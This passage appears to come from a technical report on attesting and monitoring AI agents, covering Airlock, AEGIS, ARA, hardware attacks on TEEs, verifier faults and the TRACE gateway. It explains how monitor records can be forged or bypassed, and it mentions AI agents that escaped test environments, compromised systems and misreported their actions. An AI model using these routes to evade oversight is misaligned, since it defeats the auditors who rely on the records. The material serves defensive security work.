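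| Anything after 10:02:00 | None |

The auditor still has to determine when the takeover happened. The adversary can continue the chain with the genuine key and the same boot identifier, so the ledger may show no break. A new token may still contain the approved measurement from boot.

Several of Airlock's exclusions matter if the company is dishonest. The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, which the company could attempt because it owns the server, or faults in the processor and its firmware. They also exclude denial of service, so the company can stop the monitoring VM. Misuse of approved services is not covered either. For example, an agent with permission to use the bank's payment system could pay the wrong supplier, and Airlock would only record the connection. The design reduces hidden channels between the agent and the host but cannot eliminate signals that depend on timing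 or shared hardware.

Without additional disk protection, the host could replace stored data with an older copy. Abdollahi and colleagues tested a protected file system that detects this. On their test board, it slowed reads of large blocks directly from disk from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, mainly because the board's processor has no hardware for encryption.

Airlock also relies on the user to choose suitable policies. In the invoice case, the user is the company, which could choose very permissive ones. But the ledger records every policy the monitoring VM loads, so the auditor could see which rules applied on 3 March.

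The trusted computing base is still large. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, of which 629 are in the trusted firmware. But the monitoring VM also contains a full Linux kernel, which must correctly handle requests from a possibly hostile agent.

### Airlock's speed on emulated hardware

No commercial processor with CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used QEMU, an emulator, to check that Airlock's functions worked. They measured speed on a low-cost Radxa board that lacks the CCA hardware, using software that imitates it. They describe the results as a best-effort approximation.

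| Operation | Result with Airlock | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from one VM to the other and back | 9.9 microseconds | 38.5 microseconds through the host |
| 64-byte message and its echo | 30.9 microseconds | 35.3 microseconds within one VM |
| 256-kilobyte message and its echo | 374.5 microseconds | 171.8 microseconds within one VM |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second | 51% to 70% lower than within one VM |
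| Direct 4-kilobyte disk write | | 14% higher latency, 13% lower throughput |
| Direct 1-megabyte disk write | | 10% lower throughput |
| Direct 1-megabyte disk read | | 3% to 6% lower throughput |
| 4-kilobyte write that must reach the disk before the program continues | | 2.5 times the latency, 35% lower throughput |

The paper's abstract gives the loss of file-system performance as below 15%, but that figure excludes the writes in the table's last row. Databases rely on these writes to ensure that a completed transaction survives a power cut, so a busy database inside the agent's VM could slow down noticeably. The loss of socket throughput would matter less for invoices, because even at 4.1 gigabits per second, a 10-megabyte scan takes about 0.02 seconds.

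The researchers also gave the OpenClaw agent 12 tasks and ran each task six times in each configuration. The average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 with Airlock alone and to 95.0 with Airlock and the ledger, an 11% increase overall. Local processing took 33% longer with Airlock alone, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for a language model. The averages also reflect variation in the agent's behaviour. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

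Most of the delay added by the ledger came from waiting for the outside service. Each new encrypted connection waited an average of 259 milliseconds, and a typical task opened about 15 of them. If an agent made 20 tool calls a minute and each opened a new connection, the waits would add up to about five seconds per minute. Recording file accesses took far less time. The run with the most file requests made 236,000 of them and spent 0.16 seconds recording them.

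These tests measured performance. The security claims are based on analysis of the design, not on trials in which an agent tried to defeat it.

Airlock does not yet run on Intel's or AMD's confidential VMs. Supporting either would require the chip maker's cooperation, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect AMD's to be more difficult to support. They also suggest moving the monitoring functions to a separate network processor, an approach NVIDIA is pursuing with its Sentry architecture. This would resemble Copilot's card, except that the processor would control the agent's traffic as well as observe it.

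### AEGIS and its unattested observer

AEGIS, the supercomputer monitor by Li and colleagues, observes agents in more detail but is less separated from them. A profile of the job that the user authorised sets the limits on an agent's actions, and also covers data volumes and running time. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules the machine's work, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

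On each machine, a collector watches six kinds of system call, the requests that programs make to the kernel, including those to open files, connect to the network and start programs. The collector uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Every second, the collector signs a bundle containing the agent's file accesses, data volumes and a hash of its process state, and sends it to a central verifier.

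The verifier compares each bundle with the job's profile and with the activity of other agents. For example, it raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads from the same place soon after. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran four classes of attack three times each on a 256-core server. In each class, hostile input redirected an authorised agent. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks in the first bundle after each began. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, mostly because the test started the attacks halfway through a one-second interval. Changing the interval changed the delay in proportion.

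| Time between bundles | Median delay | Verifier's use of the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

In a worst-case test that did nothing but open or read files, the collector itself made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower.

AEGIS detects a violation only after it has happened, so some data leaked before each detection. The median amount leaked ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so 519 bytes could hold 15 of them.

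In a separate simulated comparison, AEGIS caught all four attacks. Filtering outgoing data, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

AEGIS raised no alerts for 42 legitimate actions, but this sample is too small to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, it would still pass 42 in a row about 5% of the time (0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that made 20 legitimate tool calls a minute would cause about 84 false alarms an hour.

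The signed bundles record what the agent did, but they are not attestation evidence about the collector. AEGIS does not measure the collector, so nothing shows which program used its signing key. The design assumes that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve the problem of a malicious kernel.

The agent's job and the collector share that kernel, so an attacker who took over the kernel could control the records, even if a TPM had measured the kernel and the collector at startup. Moving the agent into a confidential VM would protect the collector better, but most of the system calls that AEGIS relies on would no longer reach the host's kernel.

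### Protected measurement inside a hostile application

Hardware can also protect measuring code that remains inside the program it measures. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a system that does this on Arm processors. Services such as Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest already let phones attest to an application's code when it starts. ARA extends the layered attestation behind these services to cover the application while it runs.

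ARA depends on the Permission Overlay Extension, a recent Arm feature that assigns each page of memory to one of up to eight domains. A processor register determines which domains the running code can read, write or execute, and a program can change the register with one instruction, without calling the kernel. ARA puts its measuring code in one domain, the application in another and a small entry gate between them in a third.

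The application could give itself access to the measuring code if it could change that register. ARA prevents this in several steps:

1. The phone's integrity service checks the application package, including ARA's loader, which runs first.
2. The loader checks the hash of the measuring code and starts it.
3. The measuring code checks the hashes of the application and the entry gate.
4. It removes every instruction in the application that could change the register, and sets up a filter for system calls that could weaken the separation.
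5. The application starts. If it later creates new code, ARA scans that code before letting it run.

After this, the application can reach the measuring code only through the gate, which always leads to the same starting point. A verifier can accept a key from the protected domain, and the measuring code can use it to sign its reports.

This protection would help against the saved-hash attack on Mifsud's Java monitor, but only if the intruder controls nothing beyond the application, because ARA assumes that the kernel has not been compromised. Mifsud's threat model does not make that assumption.

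Joia Neto and colleagues tested ARA by using it to record the paths that eight benchmark programs took through their code, a task similar to C-FLAT's. They compared it with sending each step to a separate process, which also keeps the log out of the application's reach, and report that ARA was 30 to 55 times faster. The Python benchmark took 1.1 seconds instead of 55.5. For the SQLite benchmark, the published times differ only about fivefold, but the published percentage implies a factor of 47, so a digit is probably missing. The comparison does not include runs without recording, so it does not show how much ARA slows an application down.

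Another test used ARA to protect a decryption key while a program decrypted a 2-gigabyte video. ARA added 0.13 seconds compared with no protection, and using a separate process instead added 8 to 12 times as much. The separate process was slower mainly because the processor switched between programs 41,000 to 123,000 times, depending on how the programs communicated, compared with about 220 times with ARA.

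No commercial device had the Permission Overlay Extension at the time, so the researchers used the QEMU emulator and an ordinary Arm processor, on which they replaced each write to the extension's missing register with a write to a different one. The prototype supports only single-threaded applications, which excludes many programs that serve language models.

ARA could record whether an AI agent's program ran its policy check before each tool call. But it protects measurement only within a single process, and agents often start other programs. Each of those programs would need its own protected domain, or a monitor outside the agent's environment would have to record what they did.

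## Demonstrated attacks on attestation hardware and on verifiers

Airlock, PAL\*M and the other designs built on TEEs depend on a genuine chip signing only true statements about the software it runs. Since late 2024, researchers have made Intel and AMD server chips sign false statements, or have extracted the signing key and signed false statements themselves. They attacked Intel's SGX enclaves and the confidential VM technologies Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

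### Attacks on the memory

A processor with a TEE encrypts what it stores in the server's memory modules, but anyone who can open the machine can replace or tamper with the modules. BadRAM, a 2024 attack, made a module report more capacity than it had. Two addresses then led to the same physical location, and an attacker could use the extra address to overwrite a confidential VM's memory. The researchers say in Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any VM that AMD's technology protected. The equipment cost about $10, according to SecurityWeek. AMD released firmware that checks the memory layout at startup, and the researchers confirmed that it works. Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report now shows that this check has run, so a verifier can require it.

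Battering RAM (2025) got past the startup check with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally during startup and redirects memory addresses afterward. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the board costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 in current servers.

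WireTap and TEE.fail, also from 2025, only observe the memory traffic. Server TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an SGX machine with DDR4, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain network on TEEs. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a blockchain project's test network and received one of its central secrets.

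In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to DDR5 and TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status UpToDate, the highest rating a verifier can see. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

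The team also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as its own, then ran workloads with no TEE protection. PAL\*M relies on the same pairing of an Intel confidential VM and an NVIDIA accelerator. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential VM.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encryption varied with every write. Intel dropped this feature when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

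In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that exploits a different gap. The processor can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The researchers' interposer silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts the cost below $200 and says that the attacker must also control the server's software. On TDX, the researchers overwrote the launch measurement so that a VM under their control could pass as a trusted one. They also switched a victim VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original state, though they showed this only under TDX's default mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

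### Attacks through software alone

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to resist, but that exclusion does not cover Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes only that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. The attack misdirects the writes that AMD's security processor uses to set memory access rules, so the rules never take effect even though the processor reports that protection is on. The attacker can then read and change a confidential VM's memory, forge attestation reports, or turn on debugging after a VM has passed attestation.

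Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5, and AMD's firmware updates also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. An auditor who accepted an AMD attestation during those eight months could not have known about the flaw.

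XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes a second software-only attack on the same internal routing that also lets an attacker forge reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Each key depends on the seed and the firmware version, so a verifier can normally tell from the key whether a chip has the latest fixes. An attacker with the seed could presumably produce the key for any version and so make an outdated chip appear up to date.

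Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes a script that achieves BadRAM's effect on personal computers whose memory modules have a configuration chip that software can modify. An attacker who already has privileged access can use it to shut down antivirus and other security monitoring. A monitor on an employee's computer would face the same risk.

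| Attack | Chips | Access and cost | What failed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access, or software if the module allows it; about $10 | Truth of the measurement | AMD fixed it in firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical; under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory | AMD plans no fix; Intel points to a stronger mode on newer chips |
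| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical; under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key | Intel plans no fix |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical; under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key on Intel, and of memory on AMD | Neither vendor plans a fix |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | Truth of the measurement; memory protection | AMD released firmware |
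| Milan seed (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Secrecy of the attestation key | An update cannot take back a leaked seed |
| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Truth of the measurement; memory protection | Public since September 2026 |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control of the host's software and brief physical access; under $200 | Freshness of memory; truth of the measurement on TDX | No simple software fix |

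### What each failure does to a monitor's records

If the company in the invoice case can read a TEE's secret memory, it can copy the record-signing key and forge records while the approved monitor passes every check. Regularly anchoring the records outside the company would still limit backdating.

If the measurement can be false, the company can run an altered monitor and the 14:00 quote will still show the approved value. Stale memory could also cause errors in an unaltered monitor. A monitor that alerts after three failed payments might, in principle, keep reading an old count of one.

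A leaked attestation key does the most damage because an attacker who has it doesn't need to run a monitor at all. A script on a laptop could answer the testing firm's hourly nonces, attest its own signing key and write a month of invented records. Frequent checks, layered measurement and restart counts would not expose the script, because their results all reach the verifier in reports signed with the leaked key.

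This can leave the auditor worse off than having no attestation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of companies alter their monitors, that honest companies pass the check 99% of the time, and that dishonest ones pass 1% of the time. After a pass, the chance that a company is dishonest is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If half of the dishonest companies can forge a pass, the 0.01 becomes about 0.5 and the answer rises to about 5%. An auditor who still believes the lower figure may not ask the bank for its list of payments, though an auditor with no attestation would certainly request it.

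The date of the leak also matters. If the company extracts the key in April, it cannot change the results that the firm stored in March, because each quote had to answer a nonce within a short time. If it extracted the key in February, all of the March results are in doubt. If the results were not stored outside the company, a key extracted in April would be enough to forge all of March.

### Who can carry out the attacks

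In 2025, AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*) because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel says that its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no integrity or replay protection. It did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and told relying parties that they "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

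Asad and colleagues describe the assumption behind these positions. A cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and owns the building, but under the threat model it is trusted only as the building's owner. This is reasonable when a customer wants protection from a cloud provider's compromised software. It fails in the invoice case if the server is in the audited company's own building, because the auditor would have to trust the suspect not to open the server.

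| Attacker | Attacks open to them | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder confined to the agent's own VM | None of those above | Keeping the monitor in a separate VM |
| An intruder who controls the host from a distance | Software attacks, and forged quotes made with a key from a server the intruder owns | Corrected firmware, and a verifier that accepts only the registered server's key |
| A company that rents a server from an independent cloud provider | Forged quotes made with a key from another server | The same key check, and the provider's guards |
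| A company that holds the server itself | All of them | Moving the server out of the company's control |

An outsider can use a physical attack without visiting the company. Chuang and colleagues point out that anyone with a leaked key can sign false reports about any machine, so an intruder could use a key extracted from a second-hand server. Registering the right server's key in advance, the remedy for Parno's cuckoo attack, also works here. But it doesn't stop the company, which can extract the registered key itself.

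### Errors on the verifier's side

An attacker doesn't need to break the chip if the verifier accepts bad evidence. One cause is an outdated endorsement. A verifier must check for keys the chip maker has revoked and firmware versions with known faults, and it usually relies on a stored copy of this information. If the testing firm refreshes its copy every 30 days and the maker revokes a key one day after a refresh, the firm can accept that key for another 29 days, or 696 hourly checks. A policy from before the Fabricked updates may also still accept the vulnerable firmware.

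Reference values can also be correct but incomplete. The Ritual employee's essay describes BadAML, a 2025 attack that uses the tables in which a host describes its hardware to a virtual machine. These tables can contain code that the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to private memory. According to the essay, Google's cloud published no signed reference values for the tables. A verifier could therefore match every value on its list and still miss code the host had added.

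The verification program can contain faults too. Sokolov's replay test on Veraison exposed a missing comparison, but other faults could let an attacker take over the verifier. The program reads certificates and binary reports from the machine under suspicion, and code that parses such input has a poor security record. An attacker who took over the testing firm's verifier could issue passing results for all of the firm's clients. Keeping the raw quotes and nonces as well as the results would let the auditor repeat the checks with different software.

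### TrustMee

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit the damage that one faulty part of a verifier can do. Every type of TEE has its own report format, so a verifier normally includes separate code for each. Trustee, an open-source verifier, runs 11 such modules inside its own process. A flaw in the module for a rare platform could therefore corrupt results for all the others. Veraison runs its modules as separate processes, which isolates them somewhat, but less than a sandbox would.

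TrustMee moves the code for each platform into a component in WebAssembly, a program format that browsers use to run untrusted code safely. The attester sends the component with its attestation evidence or names one for the verifier to fetch. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It hashes the component and checks whether someone has signed it.
2. It runs the component in a sandbox with a limit on computation. Components without a trusted signature get no network access.
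3. The component checks the chip's signature and certificates, and returns the claims it finds.
4. The verifier compares the claims with its policy and signs the result, which includes the component's hash and the signer's public key if there is one.

When the system being checked supplies the checking code, the protection comes from the policy, which must accept only approved components, just as it accepts only approved monitors. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the component's output. Otherwise, a malicious component could claim to have checked an Intel report and so select Intel's rules for itself.

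The researchers built components for SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX, and two more for software. One software component reads the policy that governs a confidential container and lists the programs, commands and debug settings it permits, whereas Trustee reports only a hash. A similar component for a monitor could show the auditor which rules were active instead of only confirming that the rule file was on a list. The other software component checks a record of the path a program took, as C-FLAT does.

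| Evidence | Time compared with Trustee's usual code | Time compared with the same code outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | 3.67 times as long | Not measured separately |
| SEV-SNP, with encryption work outside the sandbox | 1.47 times as long | Not measured separately |
| TDX | 3.3% less | 3.17 times as long |
| SGX | 6.7% less | 2.7 times as long |

TDX and SGX were slightly faster than usual only because the researchers replaced Intel's library with a quicker one. The sandbox roughly tripled the time. With the encryption work done outside the sandbox, the added time for SEV-SNP was below 3 milliseconds, which implies that even the slowest version took less than about 25 milliseconds. Compiling a new component adds a one-time delay of a quarter to half a second. These delays would not matter to a firm that checks a server every hour.

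TrustMee still depends on each approved component being correct. The error in Veraison could recur in a TrustMee component, since the component checks the nonce against the expected value. The auditor could at least tell from the component's hash which of the March results came from the faulty version. TrustMee also depends on the sandbox to contain each component. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues count two past errors in the sandbox's compiler, from 2021 and 2023, that could have let a program escape. They also assume that the TEE cannot produce valid evidence for false claims, so TrustMee would accept a quote that someone signed with a key extracted with TEE.fail.

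### Replies and what they cost

Firmware updates are the cheapest fix where they work, as they did for BadRAM and Fabricked. The operator must install them, and the verifier must then reject older versions, so honest companies that update late can also fail attestation. Newer Intel chips have an optional mode that cryptographically checks memory integrity. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but makes no such claim for WireTap, which only observes memory traffic.

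The chip maker can revoke a leaked key only after someone reports the leak, and a company that extracts the key from its own server has no reason to report it. Even after a revocation, the auditor does not know when the leak happened. If Intel revoked the server's key on 20 April, the March results might be genuine or might all have come from the laptop, and only outside sources such as the bank could help the auditor tell which.

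According to the essay, an honest operator can give a server a new identity by doing a factory reset of SGX. Intel's planned Platform Ownership Endorsement would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A reset changes the identifier on which the endorsement relies, so earlier statements become invalid. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. *TEE Anchor* proposes an organisational endorsement that would cover different vendors' TEEs.

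Such a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. A statement signed by the company in the invoice case that it holds the server would not reassure the auditor, so an independent hosting provider would have to sign. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, instead uses human witnesses who confirm that a processor is in a particular provider's premises. Inspecting every processor does not scale, according to the essay, but an auditor with one server to check needs only one visit. Neither a signed statement nor a witness shows that the verifier's connection ends at that server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, none of seven tested ways of binding evidence to a connection stopped relay attacks.

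Guarded premises make physical attacks harder but not impossible. The essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and argues that an insider would struggle to install an interposer there unnoticed. This protection depends on trusting the hosting provider, which a government can compel to cooperate in secret. A key that the company extracted before the server was moved there remains valid, so the provider should reset the server's identity on arrival, and the testing firm should register only the new key.

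If a server has to stay with the company, the auditor could seal its case. Elod asked on Intel's user forum whether an operator could combine re-provisioning with a physical audit and a lock (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*). A seal can show that someone opened the case, but only if the auditor or the testing firm inspects it and the company cannot replace it. It does not stop anyone from installing an interposer, which takes minutes for DDRop. A seal found broken in April would also put every record since the previous inspection in doubt.

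The company could also run the monitor on both an Intel server and an AMD server, and the auditor could accept only records on which the two agree. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of defeating each server, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25%. The second server would hinder an intruder who relies on Fabricked. But TEE.fail and DDRop affect both vendors, so the chances are far from independent when the attacker is an owner with physical access. Placing the two servers with different hosting providers would help more than using different chips.

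Running two monitors roughly doubles the hardware cost, and both must receive the same inputs. Supplier data also sits on two servers, either of which can leak it. If the monitor is a language model, its verdicts may differ between the machines even when neither is compromised, so the auditor would also need to set a rule for handling such differences before the month begins.

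## Products, draft standards and deployed services

The auditor and the testing firm would probably rather buy the parts of such a system than build them. By late 2026, companies were offering several of these parts, including a format for attested records, a gateway that writes them and a monitor that runs on a separate processor. The evidence about these products comes mostly from their makers' specifications, documentation and announcements. These sources can describe how a product should work, but only independent tests could show that it withstands an attacker, and few exist.

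### TRACE and its Trust Record

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for signed records of what an AI agent did and what environment it ran in. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, introduced it in June 2026 and announced on 25 August that it had contributed the format to the Linux Foundation (OPAQUE, 2026). AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators. The announcement named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE and the foundation later removed every mention of the group from their statements.

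*TRACE v0.1*, from AgenTrust, the open-source project that maintains the format, includes an example record for a payments agent. The record is an Entity Attestation Token with 12 fields.

| Field | Contents | Where the assurance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The version of TRACE | None needed, since it is a label |
| Time issued | A timestamp | The clock of the software that writes the record |
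| Subject | The agent's name | The company's identity system |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Software's report, unless the model's own server attests |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | The hardware |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, version and enforcement mode | Software takes the hash, and the hardware signs a digest that covers it |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Software's report |
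| Tool transcript | Hash of the list of tool calls, and their number | Software's report |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and a hash | The build service's statement |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result | The verifier |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | The log |
| Confirmation key | The public key for checking the record | The attestation report, if it covers the key |

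The hardware directly measures only the runtime field. The software reports the data class and tool transcript, the two fields that describe the agent's behaviour, so they are only as reliable as that software.

A reader could also easily overestimate what the example's fields establish. The model field contains a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic does not distribute those weights, so a company that uses the model through an API cannot compute the hash. The runtime field contains a link for checking the measurement, but it leads to AMD's certificate service, which provides certificates for authenticating the chip and does not supply the monitor's reference value.

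The time field in the example corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the log entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip, but a real record could contain the same contradiction if the company set the clock wrongly. The example has no nonce, so a verifier would have to establish its age another way, for instance from the log's timestamp.

### A gateway that measures itself

The project's reference implementation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway is a runtime monitor that checks each tool call the agent sends against written rules, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, it signs a Trust Record with a key that, according to AgenTrust, never leaves the TEE.

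Before the gateway accepts any calls, it hashes its own installed code, its rules and its configuration. On a confidential VM, it puts the resulting digest $d$ in the field of the attestation report that software can fill in. In simplified form,

$$d = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{rules} \,\|\, \text{configuration}), \qquad \text{report} = \text{Sign}(\text{launch measurement},\, d).$$

The chip takes the launch measurement itself, but it signs whatever value of $d$ the software supplies. An altered gateway could therefore report the approved digest, much as an intruder could defeat Mifsud's Java prototype with a saved list of hashes.

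The testing firm can rule this out only if the launch measurement covers the gateway's code. AgenTrust's quick-start instructions install the gateway as an ordinary software package, which a launch measurement normally doesn't cover. The setting for an expected measurement is optional and blank by default. The listed options for AgenTrust's verification command include the hash of the rules and the record's maximum age, but not the launch measurement, so the firm may have to compare that separately. In the invoice case, the company should build the gateway into the VM's measured image, and the firm should check both the image's measurement and $d$.

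The project has narrowed some of its claims. In June, AgenTrust's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the documentation for version 0.2.0, claimed that no code ran before the gateway measured its rules, which cannot be literally true because the gateway is itself code. The later documentation claims only that the measurement comes before the first tool call. It also lists the gateway's code and configuration as part of the measurement, which in June covered only the rules.

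The company's settings affect how much a record is worth:

- **Hardware.** With automatic selection, the gateway looks first for a confidential VM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then for a TPM, and only then for AMD's or Intel's own attestation. On another provider's confidential VM with a virtual TPM, it could therefore choose the TPM, which AgenTrust rates as giving medium assurance instead of high. The company should name the platform it wants.
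- **Enforcement.** In "enforcing" mode the gateway blocks calls that break the rules. In "advisory" mode it only logs them, and in "silent" mode it neither blocks nor logs. The auditor should therefore reject records from silent mode.
- **Age of the attestation.** By default an attestation stays valid for 24 hours. An agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute would make 28,800 calls in that time.
- **Development mode.** The gateway can run without any TEE for testing. It still signs its records, but the signature then has no hardware behind it.

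### Whether TRACE can prove what an agent did

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says in the company's announcement that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The Trust Record supports the narrower claim that an attested gateway reported certain tool calls and decisions about them.

Suppose the invoice agent reads the file of bank details through the gateway at 14:02. The record's entry for the call gives the tool's name, the data class and the decision, such as "file reader, confidential, allow". It does not name the file, so the auditor would also need a more detailed log. The entry also does not show what the tool returned, because the tool's server is outside the TEE. If the agent opened the file by running a command on its own machine, the gateway might have no record at all. AgenTrust offers an experimental sandbox to block such ways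 of bypassing the gateway.

OPAQUE explains the need for TRACE with an incident that illustrates this limit. OpenAI's agents found an unexpected path out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gateway on the expected path would not have recorded actions taken through the unexpected one. It could have proved only that its own rules stayed in force.

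Siddique (2026), the format's lead author, is more careful in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* than his company is in its announcement. He writes that an attestation does not prove that the rules are the right ones. He also says that the design assumes the attacker does not have physical possession of the machine, and cites TEE.fail as the reason. He writes that a record currently covers only the gateway's boundary, and that extending attestation to the tool's server is future work.

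Siddique also explains that attested records are more useful under the July 2026 version of MCP because any request can go to any copy of a server. No single component necessarily sees a whole interaction, so each call needs its own proof. But the gateway issues one record per session by default, and a company that wants one for each call has to configure it.

A company that runs several gateways can also omit records. If it runs four and gives the auditor the logs of only three, all three hash chains will pass. The auditor needs a list of the gateways from another source, or a public log in which every gateway must register its records. In July, Siddique described this public logging as still in development, although the example record from June already has a field for it.

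According to Siddique, the developers checked the AMD verifier against a genuine report from an Azure confidential VM and the Intel verifier against a genuine quote from Google's cloud, but had not yet done the same for the TPM. Siddique describes no attempt to deceive the gateway, so the tests show only that the verifiers can read real reports. OPAQUE cites 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so this figure does not show how many organisations use it.

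Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce the records for free, while a commercial authority vouches for them, as certificate authorities do for websites. He acknowledges that this could concentrate trust in a few companies. If the audited company pays the authority, the auditor should ask what the authority checks and who bears the losses if it makes a mistake.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

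NVIDIA moves part of the monitoring onto a different processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes the Open Agent Safety Platform, which the company launched on 28 September. One part is OpenShell, the open-source software whose supervisor Airlock runs in a confidential VM. OpenShell isolates agents and controls their access to files, networks and other resources. The other part, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit.

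*NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (2026) explains the separation of the monitor from the agent by noting that agents had broken out of several AI developers' test environments and that some had misreported what they did. A monitor that relied on the agent's own account would have recorded those false reports.

In the reference design, the agent runs on the server's main processor, and all traffic between the agent and its AI model must pass through BlueField-4. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes two Sentry components that observe the agent. DOCA Tower, a proxy, inspects the agent's network traffic, including requests to the model and the replies. According to the post's AI-generated summary, the proxy ends the encrypted connection on the card so that it can read the contents. DOCA Argus examines the server's memory, as the Copilot card did in 2004, for signs of an intruder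 or misbehaving agent. Argus is older than Sentry, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) explains how to deploy it on the previous card, BlueField-3.

In the invoice case, Sentry could see the model's request to read the bank details. It could also see the details themselves if the agent passed the file's contents back to the model, but it would not necessarily see the file being read. If the model wrote a script that opened 500 files and returned only a total, the traffic would contain the script and the total. Examining memory might reveal the script as it ran, but would probably not give a complete list of the files.

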